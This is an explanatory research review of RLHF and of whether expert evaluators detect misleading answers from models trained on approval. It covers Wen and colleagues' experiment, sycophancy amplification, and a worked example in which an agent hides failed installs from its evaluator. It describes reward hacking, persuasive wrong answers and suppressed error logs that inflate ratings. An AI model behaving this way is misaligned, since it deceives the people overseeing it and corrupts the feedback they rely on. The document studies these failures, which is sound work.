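# Whether Expert Evaluators Detect Misleading Answers from Language Models Trained on Human Approval

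## How models are trained on human approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce outputs that score highly on a reward derived from human judgments. A language model is a computer program that generates text. Developers first train it to predict the next word across a very large body of writing, and later use RLHF to get answers that people find good. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022, and AI companies still train on human judgments.

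People can be mistaken about which answers are good, and an evaluator who approves a false but persuasive answer encourages the model to produce more like it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that RLHF made wrong answers more convincing to experienced readers and programmers while correctness barely improved. A later re-examination traced much of this effect to flaws in the training set-up. Whether expertise protects evaluators from such answers is a separate question, and it depends on distinctions that the everyday words "good" and "expert" tend to blur.

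### From judgments to a reward

The standard method has three steps, which Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces to OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT model. In the first step, developers train the model on example questions with good answers until it replies in that form. This step is needed because a model trained only to predict the next word continues whatever text it receives. When Lambert gave one such model the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied George W. Bush's name and then continued with loosely related facts, as a web page might. The model produced by this first step is called the starting policy, where "policy" means the language model that will be trained to earn reward.

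Next, people compare outputs. An evaluator sees a prompt with two answers and says which is better, often on a scale running from "A is much better" to "B is much better", which developers commonly reduce to a plain choice. The developer then trains a reward model, a separate model that predicts human judgments and takes the place of people during training. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the usual formula, here in simplified notation:

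P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B). If the scores are equal, the model predicts that evaluators will split evenly. If A leads by one point, it predicts that they will choose A about 73% of the time, and if A leads by two points, about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. The formula doesn't include correctness, so if A is false and B is true but 73% of evaluators prefer A, the reward model that best fits their choices scores A one point higher.

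In the last step the policy writes answers to a large number of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), alters the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy. Training then maximizes, on average,

r(answer) − β × (distance from the starting policy)

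where β sets how strongly the penalty holds the policy back. The human evaluators have normally left the scene by this point, because consulting them about each new answer would cost too much.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a paper on the statistics of the method that shares its main title with Lambert's book, describes one-stage techniques that skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly on the comparisons. The most notable is Direct Preference Optimization. The comparisons still come from the same people, so their mistakes can still reach the policy. Developers can also use an AI model's judgments in place of human ones. According to Lambert, as of 2026 one human preference costs from about $1 to more than $10, while a judgment from an AI model costs less than a cent. AI feedback therefore supplies a good part of the training signal, though the leading companies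 still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

Those companies disclose little about the mixture. Anthropic reports in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it uses crowd workers to help improve its models through "preference selection", among other tasks. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used during reinforcement learning, and adds that chats on which users leave feedback, for example with a thumbs button, may be used in training. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions data the company created with experienced professionals, but doesn't specify whether those professionals write answers or judge them.

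### Correctness, judgment and reward

Suppose that a policy writes a short program to find the median of a list of numbers, and that the program works for lists of odd length and fails for lists of even length. An evaluator with five minutes tries it on two lists, both of which happen to have an odd number of entries, and approves it. The reward model, having learned from many such approvals, gives the program a high score. Three quantities are in play here, and they do not agree:

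- Correctness is whether the answer is right according to a trusted reference, such as a full test suite or careful experts with no time limit. The median program is incorrect.
- The human's judgment is what an actual evaluator concludes, usually alone and in limited time. The evaluator judged the program correct.
- The training reward is the automatic score that stands in for that judgment while the policy learns. The program's score is high.

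Wen and colleagues write correctness as R\*, human judgment as R^human and the reward used in training as R^train. Judgment differs from correctness when evaluators make mistakes, and reward differs from judgment when the reward model fails to imitate the evaluators. A perfect reward model would remove only the second difference, because it would still reproduce the evaluators' errors.

Reward models mostly learn from evaluators' judgments about which of two answers is better. As Lambert points out, the answer an evaluator picks is often incorrect and merely better than the alternative. In studies of misleading answers, however, evaluators mostly judge whether an answer is correct.

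In some domains, developers train models on correctness rather than human approval. Where a program can check the result, as with a mathematics problem whose final answer is known, they can reward the model for passing the check. This technique, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is now used alongside RLHF to train most advanced models. But such a check requires a known answer or a thorough set of tests, and much of what people ask of language models has neither.

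The alternative is a panel of experts with no time limit, which Wen and colleagues consider too expensive for large-scale training or evaluation. A rough estimate supports this view. One of the reward models in their study learned from 38,716 comparisons, which would cost about $194,000 at $5 each, a price within Lambert's range. Having four experts spend an hour on each comparison, at an assumed $50 an hour, would cost about $7.7 million. The right experts can also be scarce, which may be a bigger constraint than money. Anthropic lists a tendency to make mistakes that "require significant expertise to catch" among the weaknesses of Claude Mythos 5.1 in advanced biology.

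### Measuring evaluators' mistakes

To test whether evaluators catch wrong answers, researchers need outputs whose correctness they already know. They ask people to judge each output and compare those judgments with the known answers. The table shows 100 invented judgments, each of a different output.

| | Evaluator judges it correct | Evaluator judges it wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is right | 40 | 10 | 50 |
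| Output is wrong | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

Half of the 100 outputs are right, so correctness is 50%. The approval rate is the share of outputs that evaluators judge correct, whether or not they are. Evaluators approved 55 outputs, so it is 55%. The evaluation error rate is the share of all judgments that are mistaken. Evaluators rejected 10 right outputs and accepted 15 wrong ones, so it is 25%. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, which is 15 out of 50, or 30%.

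In this example, the developer then trains the policy further. Correctness stays at 50%, and evaluators treat the right outputs as before, but they accept 30 of the 50 wrong outputs instead of 15. The evaluation error rate rises from 25% to 40%, and the false positive rate doubles to 60%. The approval rate also rises, from 55% to 70%, so anyone who looked only at approval would conclude that the model had improved a good deal, even though it solves no more problems than before.

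A rise in approval without a rise in correctness does not always mean that the policy has become more misleading. Training might have taught it to explain its right answers more clearly, so that evaluators now accept all 50 of them but still only 15 of the wrong ones. Approval would then rise to 65% with correctness again unchanged, and the evaluation error rate would fall to 15%. The false positive rate distinguishes the two cases because it rises only when evaluators accept more of the wrong answers.

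The false positive rate can also make an evaluator look better than they are. Someone who rejects everything never accepts a wrong answer and so scores 0%, despite misjudging every right one. When most outputs are right, the evaluation error rate can instead make an overly trusting evaluator look good. With 90 right outputs and 10 wrong ones, someone who approves everything has an error rate of only 10% but misses every wrong output. Showing that experts are harder to fool therefore requires both figures, since otherwise a merely suspicious expert looks the same as a discerning one.

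Comparing a model before and after training brings one more complication. If training corrected the obvious errors and left the subtle ones, the remaining wrong answers would be harder to spot even though none of them had become more persuasive. Wen and colleagues deal with this by computing the false positive rate only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. (Their printed definitions of the evaluation error rate and the false positive rate contain the symbol for the training reward where the human's judgment belongs, but their main results come from real human evaluators.)

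### Misleading people and exploiting a reward model

Reward hacking means raising the training reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. Much of it is easy to spot. Lambert describes policies that repeat rare fragments of text because the reward model has a quirk that gives them high scores. Paulus and colleagues (2017) trained a summarizer on ROUGE, a score that counts overlapping words, and got high-scoring summaries that were barely readable. In these cases the approval rate doesn't rise with the reward, because people reject such outputs on sight. A developer who reads a few samples will also notice the problem.

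Misleading a person is harder than misleading the reward model, because training acts on the policy through the reward and not through the judgment of a person who reads the answers afterwards. To become better at convincing that person, the policy has to exploit a weakness that the person and the reward model share. This is quite possible when the reward model learned from people with the same weakness. If evaluators tend to credit long and confident answers, a reward model that imitates them will too, and a policy that learns to write such answers may raise both its reward and its approval rate. Misleading a person is also more harmful, because the developer can no longer detect the problem by spot-checking answers.

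Some research on reward hacking does not test for this second gap. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) avoided the expense of human labels by using a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of humans. They trained a second reward model on the gold-standard model's labels and measured how the gold score changed as they optimized against the second model. This design can show a policy exploiting differences between the two reward models, but it cannot show that the gold-standard model gave a wrong score, because the experiment treats that model's scores as correct.

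Unintended sophistry occurs when ordinary training makes a model better at convincing evaluators of wrong answers, without the developer intending it. Wen and colleagues named this "U-Sophistry" in 2024. Intended sophistry is misleading behavior that researchers deliberately induce with special prompts, data or rewards. Sharma and colleagues (2023) instructed a model to deceive people in the human part of a study on flattery. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a model on data that taught it to write subtly vulnerable code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt, and Denison and colleagues (2024) used rewards with known flaws built in. "Intended" and "unintended" refer to the aims of the developer or researcher and don't imply that the model has a purpose of its own. A model can become more misleading simply because misleading answers earned more reward.

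Experiments with intended sophistry show that a model can behave in these ways when researchers set out to cause this, but they leave open whether the usual training method, with a reward that nobody designed to be exploited, produces the same behavior.

### What makes an evaluator better

In this literature, "expert" and the vaguer phrase "a better evaluator" can refer to at least four abilities. The first is subject knowledge, as when a pharmacist knows without looking it up that two drugs interact. The second is skill at checking, such as tracing a quotation back to its source or choosing the test that will break a program. A good copy editor may have plenty of this skill while knowing nothing about drugs. The third is general cognitive ability, which reasoning tests are meant to measure and which may help with an unfamiliar argument where no specialist knowledge applies. The fourth is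 knowledge of AI errors gained through training, for instance that language models sometimes invent references and present them in the same assured tone as real ones.

Subject knowledge and skill at checking AI answers don't always occur together. A senior physician may never have checked an AI answer, and a bright student who has taken a short course on AI errors may still lack the facts needed to recognize one. Success with one kind of answer also doesn't guarantee success with another, since detecting a false premise requires subject knowledge, while detecting a fabricated quotation mostly requires opening the source. Time and tools also affect how well people judge, but they are working conditions rather than traits of the evaluator. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study had relevant experience in reading or Python programming, but the study did not compare more capable evaluators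 with less capable ones, a limitation noted in its discussion.

The question is whether having more of any of these four abilities lowers the false positive rate on answers from a policy optimized for approval, and whether it limits how much the optimization raises that rate. One effect can occur without the other. Suppose laypeople accept 40% of wrong answers before RLHF and 60% after it, while experts accept 20% before and 40% after. The experts still accept fewer wrong answers, but training has raised both groups' rates by 20 percentage points. If the experts' rate had stayed at 20%, expertise would have protected them from the effect of training. Most of the direct evidence on experts comes from wrong answers that were never optimized to pass an evaluator, such as errors that researchers planted in AI advice. This evidence can show how often experts accept such answers, but not how much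 more often they would accept wrong answers from a policy after it was trained on approval.

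## Why optimizing approval favors errors that evaluators miss

Because RLHF reinforces the kinds of answers that evaluators approve, it discourages the errors they catch and encourages the errors that get past them.

In a simplified example of training with invented numbers, a policy writes 100 wrong answers, of which 80 are plain and 20 are polished, meaning that they come with a fluent and confident justification. Evaluators accept 5% of the plain answers and 60% of the polished ones, or 4 plain and 12 polished answers. The developer then trains the policy to imitate the accepted answers. Polished answers now make up 75% of its wrong answers instead of 20%, and evaluators accept 46% of its wrong answers instead of 16%. After another round, 97% of its wrong answers are polished and evaluators accept 59%. The evaluators are as careful as they were at the start and the polished answers are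 no more convincing, so the acceptance rate rises only because a larger share of the wrong answers are polished. This can happen without the policy intending to deceive or knowing what evaluators overlook, because their approvals determine which answers it learns to imitate.

RLHF shifts the mixture by degrees instead of discarding answers outright. For the training objective given earlier, reward minus β times the distance from the starting policy, the ideal result has a simple form (∝ means "is proportional to"):

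new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × e^(r/β)

With β = 1, training multiplies an answer's probability relative to one that scores a point lower by about 2.7. With β = 0.5, the factor is about 7.4. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this form to prove that a trait becomes more common after training exactly when it correlates positively with the weight e^(r/β) among the starting policy's answers. They study sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. For each of many prompts that stated such a belief, they collected 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number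 of answers grew, agreement became more frequent on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher on average, and less frequent on the others.

### When polish earns more than accuracy

A policy can raise its approval rate by getting more answers right or by making its wrong answers more acceptable. Let p be the chance that an answer is right, a the chance that an evaluator accepts a right answer, and m the chance that the evaluator accepts a wrong one, which is the false positive rate. Then

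approval = p·a + (1 − p)·m

Polishing the wrong answers raises m by some amount Δm and leaves p alone, so it adds (1 − p)·Δm to approval. Greater accuracy raises p by Δp. It replaces wrong answers, which the evaluator accepts at rate m, with right answers, which the evaluator accepts at rate a, and so it adds Δp·(a − m). Polish earns more than accuracy when

(1 − p)·Δm > Δp·(a − m)

The table applies the formula to two hypothetical evaluators, a novice and an expert in the subject of the answers. Each accepts 90% of correct answers.

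| | Chance of being right (p) | Novice's m | Novice's approval | Expert's m | Expert's approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Polished answers | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.775 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| More accurate answers | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.58 |

Polish raises the novice's approval by 17.5 percentage points, while accuracy raises it by 6. For the expert, polish adds 5 points and accuracy adds 8. A model trained on the expert's approval therefore gains more from accuracy than from polish, the reverse of a model trained on the novice's.

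The direction of training depends mostly on how much presentation shifts an evaluator's judgment, and little on how strict the evaluator is. For polish to receive more approval than a ten-point gain in accuracy, it has to raise the novice's false positive rate by more than 12 points or the expert's by more than 16, which are similar thresholds. But polish raises the novice's rate by 35 points and the expert's by only 10. If it also raised the expert's rate by 35 points, from 0.10 to 0.45, polished answers would score 0.675 and training would again favor polish over accuracy, even though this expert would still accept far fewer wrong answers than the novice.

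The gain from polishing also depends on the difficulty of the task, because polishing raises approval only for wrong answers. If the policy is right 90% of the time, polishing adds 3.5 points with the novice, while eliminating the remaining errors would add 6. If the policy is right 10% of the time, polishing adds 31.5 points.

Statisticians call a − m Youden's index, which measures how well a judge separates right answers from wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of automated checkers, explain that the index scales the part of the training signal that concerns correctness. When the index is zero, the reward contains no information about correctness, and when it is below zero, training pushes toward wrong answers. Polish lowers the index. In the example, the novice's index falls from 0.60 to 0.25, so the same gain in accuracy raises the reward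 less than half as much as before.

### An expert with a blind spot

The expert's false positive rate of 0.10 is an average over many kinds of error, so the expert may still rarely catch one particular kind. For example, a statistician might check every calculation but never check whether a cited dataset exists. Suppose this expert accepts 80% of wrong answers whose only fault is an invented dataset. If a policy answers correctly half the time and all its errors are of this kind, its approval rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.85. That is 35 points higher than for plain answers, whereas improving the accuracy of plain answers from 50% to 60% adds only 8 points. Once all the policy's errors are invented datasets, the same improvement in accuracy adds only one point.

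An ordinary test of the expert could easily miss the problem. If 5% of ordinary wrong answers have a fault the expert tends to miss, and the expert accepts about 6% of the rest, the false positive rate is 10%, and a researcher will report that the expert catches 90% of errors. After training concentrates the errors in this blind spot, the same expert catches 20%. A detection rate measured on ordinary errors may therefore overstate the rate on errors selected to pass that expert. The size of the overstatement depends on the expert's blind spots, which an average doesn't reveal.

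Something similar happens to automated checkers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a small language model trained to check mathematical answers, which did well on a fixed set of them. When researchers used it to supply the reward for another model, its scores began to diverge sharply from those of a stronger reference checker after about 450 training steps. The model in training had learned to give answers that often passed even though they were only a single character, such as an opening brace, or a long run of gibberish. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of checkers for robots, concludes more generally that an agreement rate measured without optimization overstates a checker's value to a policy trained on it. These cases support the selection argument but are weak evidence of how strongly it applies to people, who would immediately reject a lone brace. Gupta and Joshi also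 caution that nobody has directly measured how far fixed tests understate exploitable errors during reinforcement learning.

Testing an evaluator before training can reveal a blind spot if the test includes the kind of error the evaluator misses. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studied models that explain why a security rule allowed or blocked an action. The true reasons could be computed exactly, so the researchers could compare each checker's score with the truth. One checker gave credit when the cited facts were enough to settle the decision, no matter how many irrelevant facts were cited with them. Before training, the researchers gave it sample explanations, including some padded with irrelevant facts, and it preferred the worse of two explanations about 21% of the time. They then trained a model to score well with this checker. The checker's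 score ended at 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. In one example from late in training, the model cited eight facts when three were enough to settle the decision. The earlier test had predicted this kind of failure, though the size of the damage varied between replications. A comparable test of human experts would need to include errors they are likely to miss, as well as a sample of everyday mistakes.

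Using several experts helps if their blind spots differ. Suppose ten experts each supply a tenth of the judgments, and a policy exploits the blind spot of just one. The average false positive rate rises from 0.10 to 0.17, which adds 3.5 points of approval, less than the 8 points available from accuracy. This protection disappears if the experts share a blind spot, as people with the same training and time limit may well. It also weakens if the policy can tell which evaluator it faces and make errors only for those likely to miss them. AI judges share many of their errors. According to one result in Gupta and Joshi's survey, the errors of nine leading models were so correlated that together the models amounted to about two independent votes.

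### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Some errors leave no trace in what the evaluator sees. When a language model works as an agent, running commands or searching the web, its evaluator often sees a summary or a log and has to infer the rest. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a mathematical account of this situation. Every course of events has a true value G. The evaluator sees only some observations, forms a belief about what produced them, and assigns the value expected under that belief, G_obs. The difference yields two kinds of error:

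overestimation = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation = max(0, G − G_obs)

Standard RLHF treats the evaluator's choices as if they reflected G, so it trains the policy to maximize the average of G_obs. Lang and colleagues define two ways the resulting policy can go wrong compared with a reference policy, which in their main result is the policy with the highest true value. In deceptive inflation, the evaluator overestimates the trained policy more on average, and the policy also looks better to the evaluator. In overjustification, the evaluator underestimates the trained policy less on average, but the policy's true value is lower because it gives up too much to make its good work visible.

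Assuming that the same events always produce the same observations, they prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever the policy that looks best is not truly best and the truly best policy does not look best. This follows because apparent value minus true value equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. Moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises apparent value and lowers true value, so the difference grows. That can only happen if average overestimation rises or average underestimation falls.

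The approval formula is the special case in which a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and the evaluator either accepts or rejects each answer. The average true value is then p, and the average apparent value is the approval rate. Average overestimation is (1 − p)·m, and average underestimation is p·(1 − a). For the novice reading polished answers, these are 0.325 and 0.05, and their difference of 0.275 is the gap between 77.5% approval and 50% correctness.

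One of the paper's examples shows both failures. An agent installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, a package that needs the driver. The driver alone is worth 1, and both together are worth 11. A failed attempt at CUDA lowers the total to −4, or to −5 if the agent suppressed the error message. The evaluator reads only the log, where a suppressed failure looks the same as no attempt.

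Suppose that the attempt succeeds half the time, and that an evaluator who sees no mention of CUDA thinks a hidden failure and no attempt are equally likely. The evaluator then values such a log at −2, halfway between −5 for a hidden failure and 1 for no attempt. An agent that leaves errors visible has an average value of 3.5, and the evaluator rates it at 3.5 too. An agent that suppresses errors has a true average value of 3, but the evaluator rates it at 4.5, so training selects suppression, which is deceptive inflation. The evaluator would rate the agent that leaves errors visible higher only if it put the probability of a hidden failure above 5/6.

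An evaluator's suspicion can also lead to errors. If the attempt to install CUDA succeeds only one time in ten, the agent should install the driver and stop, which has a value of 1. But an evaluator who is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure values this correct decision at −4.4. A visible attempt at CUDA has a higher average value, −2.5, so training selects it. Making an attempt that will probably fail, because its log avoids suspicion, is called overjustification. In simulations with an artificial evaluator, Lang and colleagues found that ordinary RLHF chose these actions in both cases.

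An expert in system administration may know that a silent log is a bad sign, and this knowledge can remove the advantage of deceptive inflation. But the expert still can't see the missing message, and an expert who becomes distrustful in general will penalize honest work. The model also assumes an evaluator who calculates expected values over everything that might have happened, which no real evaluator does.

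### Correcting for what evaluators believe

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, extend the theory to evaluators who see everything but lack the competence to judge it, such as someone reading a mathematical proof that is too hard for them. They distinguish the features an output has, such as whether a proof is correct, from the features the evaluator believes it has. Feedback depends on the believed features, so a developer who knew those beliefs could use them to interpret the feedback. In an early OpenAI experiment, evaluators watching a video rewarded a simulated robot hand that was merely in front of a ball because they thought it was grasping the ball. Their approval is misleading about the value of that movement, but it is good evidence that they valued grasping.

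Whether this correction works depends on how varied the evaluator's beliefs are. If an evaluator takes every clear answer to be correct and every unclear one to be wrong, the feedback reveals only the combined value the evaluator places on clarity and correctness, and more feedback cannot separate the two. If the evaluator recognizes even some clear answers as wrong, those cases reveal the value of clarity alone, and subtracting it from the combined value gives the value of correctness. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the feedback determines the true values if every combination of features that outputs have can be written as a weighted sum of combinations that the evaluator at some point believes an output has. Evaluators therefore do not have to judge every output correctly for the correction to work.

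The basic theory assumes that the developer knows both the evaluator's beliefs and the true features of each output. If a developer already knew which proofs were correct, much of the problem would be gone. Lang and Forré relax this requirement and propose extracting the features from the internal representations of large AI models, but they did not test the proposal. Earlier simulations by Lang and colleagues used exact knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs. Correcting for those beliefs produced the best action in three of the four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, though the researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck.

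### When the argument fails

The selection argument describes a pressure on the policy, and three circumstances can keep that pressure from producing more misleading answers.

Accuracy may be easy to gain. If the effort that polishes the policy's wrong answers could instead raise its accuracy by 30 points, the accuracy gain would add 18 points of approval even with the novice, compared with 17.5 from polish. The starting policy may also be accurate enough on the subject that it rarely writes the misleading answer. Shapira and colleagues show that the change in a trait's frequency is proportional to the product of the shares of starting answers with and without it, so a trait that almost never occurs at the start will increase little unless its reward is extremely high.

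Evaluators' misses may be random. Someone who overlooks 30% of errors through lapses of attention, however the answer is written, has the same m for every style, so Δm is zero and only accuracy raises approval. Gupta and Joshi find that random errors in automated checkers mostly slow learning down. In one study they cite, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and a model still scored 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% under clean rewards. In another, the checker wrongly accepted any response containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 86% to 0.6%. The policy didn't adopt a trigger that worked only half the time, because it was not worth exploiting. Uniform generosity is similarly harmless because, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking of answers unchanged.

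Even random misses make whatever passes evaluation look better than it is. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a harmful change with a true effect of −1, measured with random error of standard deviation 1. If a developer accepts the change only when the measured effect is positive, the measurements of accepted changes are on average 1.53 too high, so the harmful change appears to be an improvement of about 0.53. But this error has no pattern that a policy could learn to reproduce.

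Human evaluators probably miss some errors for reasons that are effectively random to the policy, such as fatigue, and others because of a consistent weakness for a certain style. Wen and colleagues cite studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or verbose, and a language model can write in all of these ways on demand. For experts, the share of misses that are systematic matters more than the total number. A specialist who misses 20% of errors at random gives the policy less to exploit than one who misses 10%, all of the same kind.

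Finally, optimization may be too weak to reach the errors that pay best. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which a policy chooses among three outputs. A good one and a mediocre one each have a starting probability of 49%, and a bad one has 2%. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the bad output narrowly comes first. The formula for the ideal trained policy then gives these averages:

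| | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Weak optimization (β = 0.05) | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Strong optimization (β = 0.005) | 0.63 | 0.55 |

Weak optimization mostly replaces the mediocre output with the good one, which improves quality, but strong optimization then replaces the good output with the bad one. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), however, discusses results suggesting that optimization stays useful when extreme quality is more common than extreme scoring errors, and becomes useless or harmful as extreme errors become the more common of the two. A developer cannot tell from the reward which case applies, because the reward in the table rises at both steps.

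## The 2024 experiment with skilled readers and programmers

If the selection argument is right, people will accept more wrong answers from a policy after it has been trained on human approval. Wen and colleagues tested this by having people judge answers from the same policies before and after RLHF, and published the results at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025. The study used 150 hours of human evaluation and covered two tasks, reading comprehension and programming, for which the researchers already had reliable answers.

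### Two tasks and three rewards

The reading task used QuALITY, a collection of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. Three to five people with no time limit had settled the correct answer to each question. *QuALITY* (2021), the paper that introduced the collection, reports dropping any question that most of them found ambiguous or unanswerable. In the harder part of the collection, the same people rated 81.3% of questions as needing at least a long paragraph or two of context. Wen and colleagues reduced the four original options to two, the correct one and the wrong one that had attracted the most votes. The policy had to pick an option and write an argument for it.

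The programming task used APPS, a collection of difficult algorithmic problems. Each problem comes with a reference solution and a set of tests, 34 on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

The reading policy was Llama-2-7B and the programming policy was Deepseek-Coder-7B, both small models with about seven billion parameters. The researchers first trained the reading policy to imitate 531 answers with arguments, and the programming policy to imitate reference solutions to 2,148 problems. They then trained both with PPO, using 8,525 reading questions and 2,165 programming problems.

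The experiment used two reward models for the reading task. The task-specific model learned from people's verdicts on arguments that humans or the language model GPT-4 had written about reading-comprehension questions. Khan and colleagues (2024) had collected these verdicts from judges who had no time limit. The general model learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users submit a prompt, see answers from two models and choose the better one. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that flaws in the training set-up account for much of what the experiment found.

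For programming, no collection of human judgments was large enough to train a reward model, so the researchers built a substitute. In a pilot study, their evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests when checking programs and avoided complicated inputs. The researchers therefore gave a program full reward if it passed the two simplest tests in APPS, defined as those that the most programs from the starting policy could pass.

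This reward closely resembled human judgment. Its correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship, and the correlation between one evaluator and another was only slightly higher, at 0.63. The verdicts' correlation with actual correctness was 0.49, so they tracked success on two easy tests more closely than whether the program worked. A policy trained on this reward had no incentive to pass more than those two tests, because a program that failed the other 32 received the same reward as one that passed them all.

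### Who judged the answers

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 45 people through the freelancing site Upwork. All were native English speakers with experience in reading and question-answering, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. After each person had judged ten practice arguments, the researchers dismissed those with very low accuracy, especially those who agreed blindly with the model, and kept 35.

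For the programming part, the researchers hired 20 people, mainly college students of computer science or electronic engineering. All had experience with Python, and some had taken part in programming competitions. After each person had evaluated ten practice programs, the researchers dismissed those whose evaluations looked like ChatGPT's work or who had rejected programs because of tests they had written in the wrong format, leaving ten.

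The evaluators' expertise was mostly in checking answers. The reading questions were about particular stories and articles, so judging the answers depended more on finding evidence in the text than on knowing a subject. The programmers also needed some subject knowledge, but they were students, not professional software testers. The screening had removed the most credulous readers, so the results are unlikely to be due to a few people who approved everything.

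Readers had three minutes to consider the question, the passage, the two options and the policy's argument. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, the average passage alone would take about 15 minutes, so a reader could cover about a fifth of it. Experience can help a reader choose which fifth to read, but the rest still goes unread. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the program and write their own tests. The researchers disabled copying so that nobody could paste the code into ChatGPT.

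Evaluators chose one of five levels of confidence that the output was correct, from 0% to 100%. Wen and colleagues counted anything above 50% as approval, so "unsure" counted as rejection. Readers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Programmers who gave a verdict with full confidence earned $9 if it was correct and $1 if it was wrong, while "unsure" earned them $2. A programmer who guessed at random with full confidence would earn $5 on average, more than double the pay for "unsure". The researchers wanted to discourage "unsure", and they caution that the confidence levels are not true probabilities.

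No evaluator saw the same question twice or knew which version of the policy had written the output. The researchers selected 250 questions in each of the three settings. The two versions were both right or both wrong on 200 of these, in a balanced mix, and only one version was right on the other 50. The researchers weighted the judgments to match how often each situation occurred overall.

### Approval rose and correctness did not

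The table gives the results before and after RLHF.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | up 6.0 points | up 9.4 points | up 14.3 points |
| Evaluation error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the settings, and with the general reward it fell by 1.8 points. A developer who relied on these evaluators would have seen progress in all three. (The two reading columns have different starting figures even though the starting policy was the same, probably because the researchers selected the questions separately for each trained policy.)

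In the reading task, the rise in the false positive rate from 41.0% to 65.1% can't come from the trained version choosing more tempting wrong answers. The rate covers only questions that both versions got wrong, and each question had only one wrong option, so both versions gave the same wrong answer and differed only in their arguments.

The comparison is harder to interpret for programming, because RLHF may have replaced programs that fail on every input with programs that fail only on rare ones. In two of the paper's example pairs, the trained policy's program passed more of the APPS tests than the starting policy's (26.8% versus none, and 44.7% versus 34.2%). In two other pairs, the trained policy's program passed far fewer tests, and the evaluator still accepted it.

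The published figures also reveal which kind of mistake became more common. An evaluator can err by accepting a wrong answer, which raises the approval rate, or by rejecting a right one, which lowers it. As shares of all outputs,

change in wrong answers accepted = ½ × (change in error + change in approval − change in correctness)

change in right answers rejected = ½ × (change in error − change in approval + change in correctness)

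With the general reward, the share of outputs that were wrong but accepted rose by 9.3 points, and the share that were right but rejected fell by 1.9. In programming, approval and evaluator error both rose by about 14 points, and nearly all the additional mistakes were wrong programs that evaluators accepted. With the task-specific reward, evaluator error rose by 15.6 points but approval rose by only 6.0. If correctness is treated as unchanged, wrong answers that readers accepted account for about 11 points of the increase in error, and right answers that they rejected account for about 5.

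This explains how the error rate could reach 58.5%, which is worse than guessing between two options. When half the answers are right, a reader who approved everything would be wrong half the time, so gullibility alone does not explain the figure. Readers would have to accept wrong answers about 17 percentage points more often than right ones. That would put Youden's index at about −0.17, low enough for further training on these verdicts to favor wrong answers. The treatment of "unsure" may account for part of the error rate, because answering "unsure" about a right answer counted as a mistake.

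After RLHF, readers marked more wrong answers as correct with 100% confidence, while programmers mostly moved to 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues attribute the programmers' caution to knowing that the problems were hard and that programs are rarely free of bugs.

### Chance, effort and a different reward

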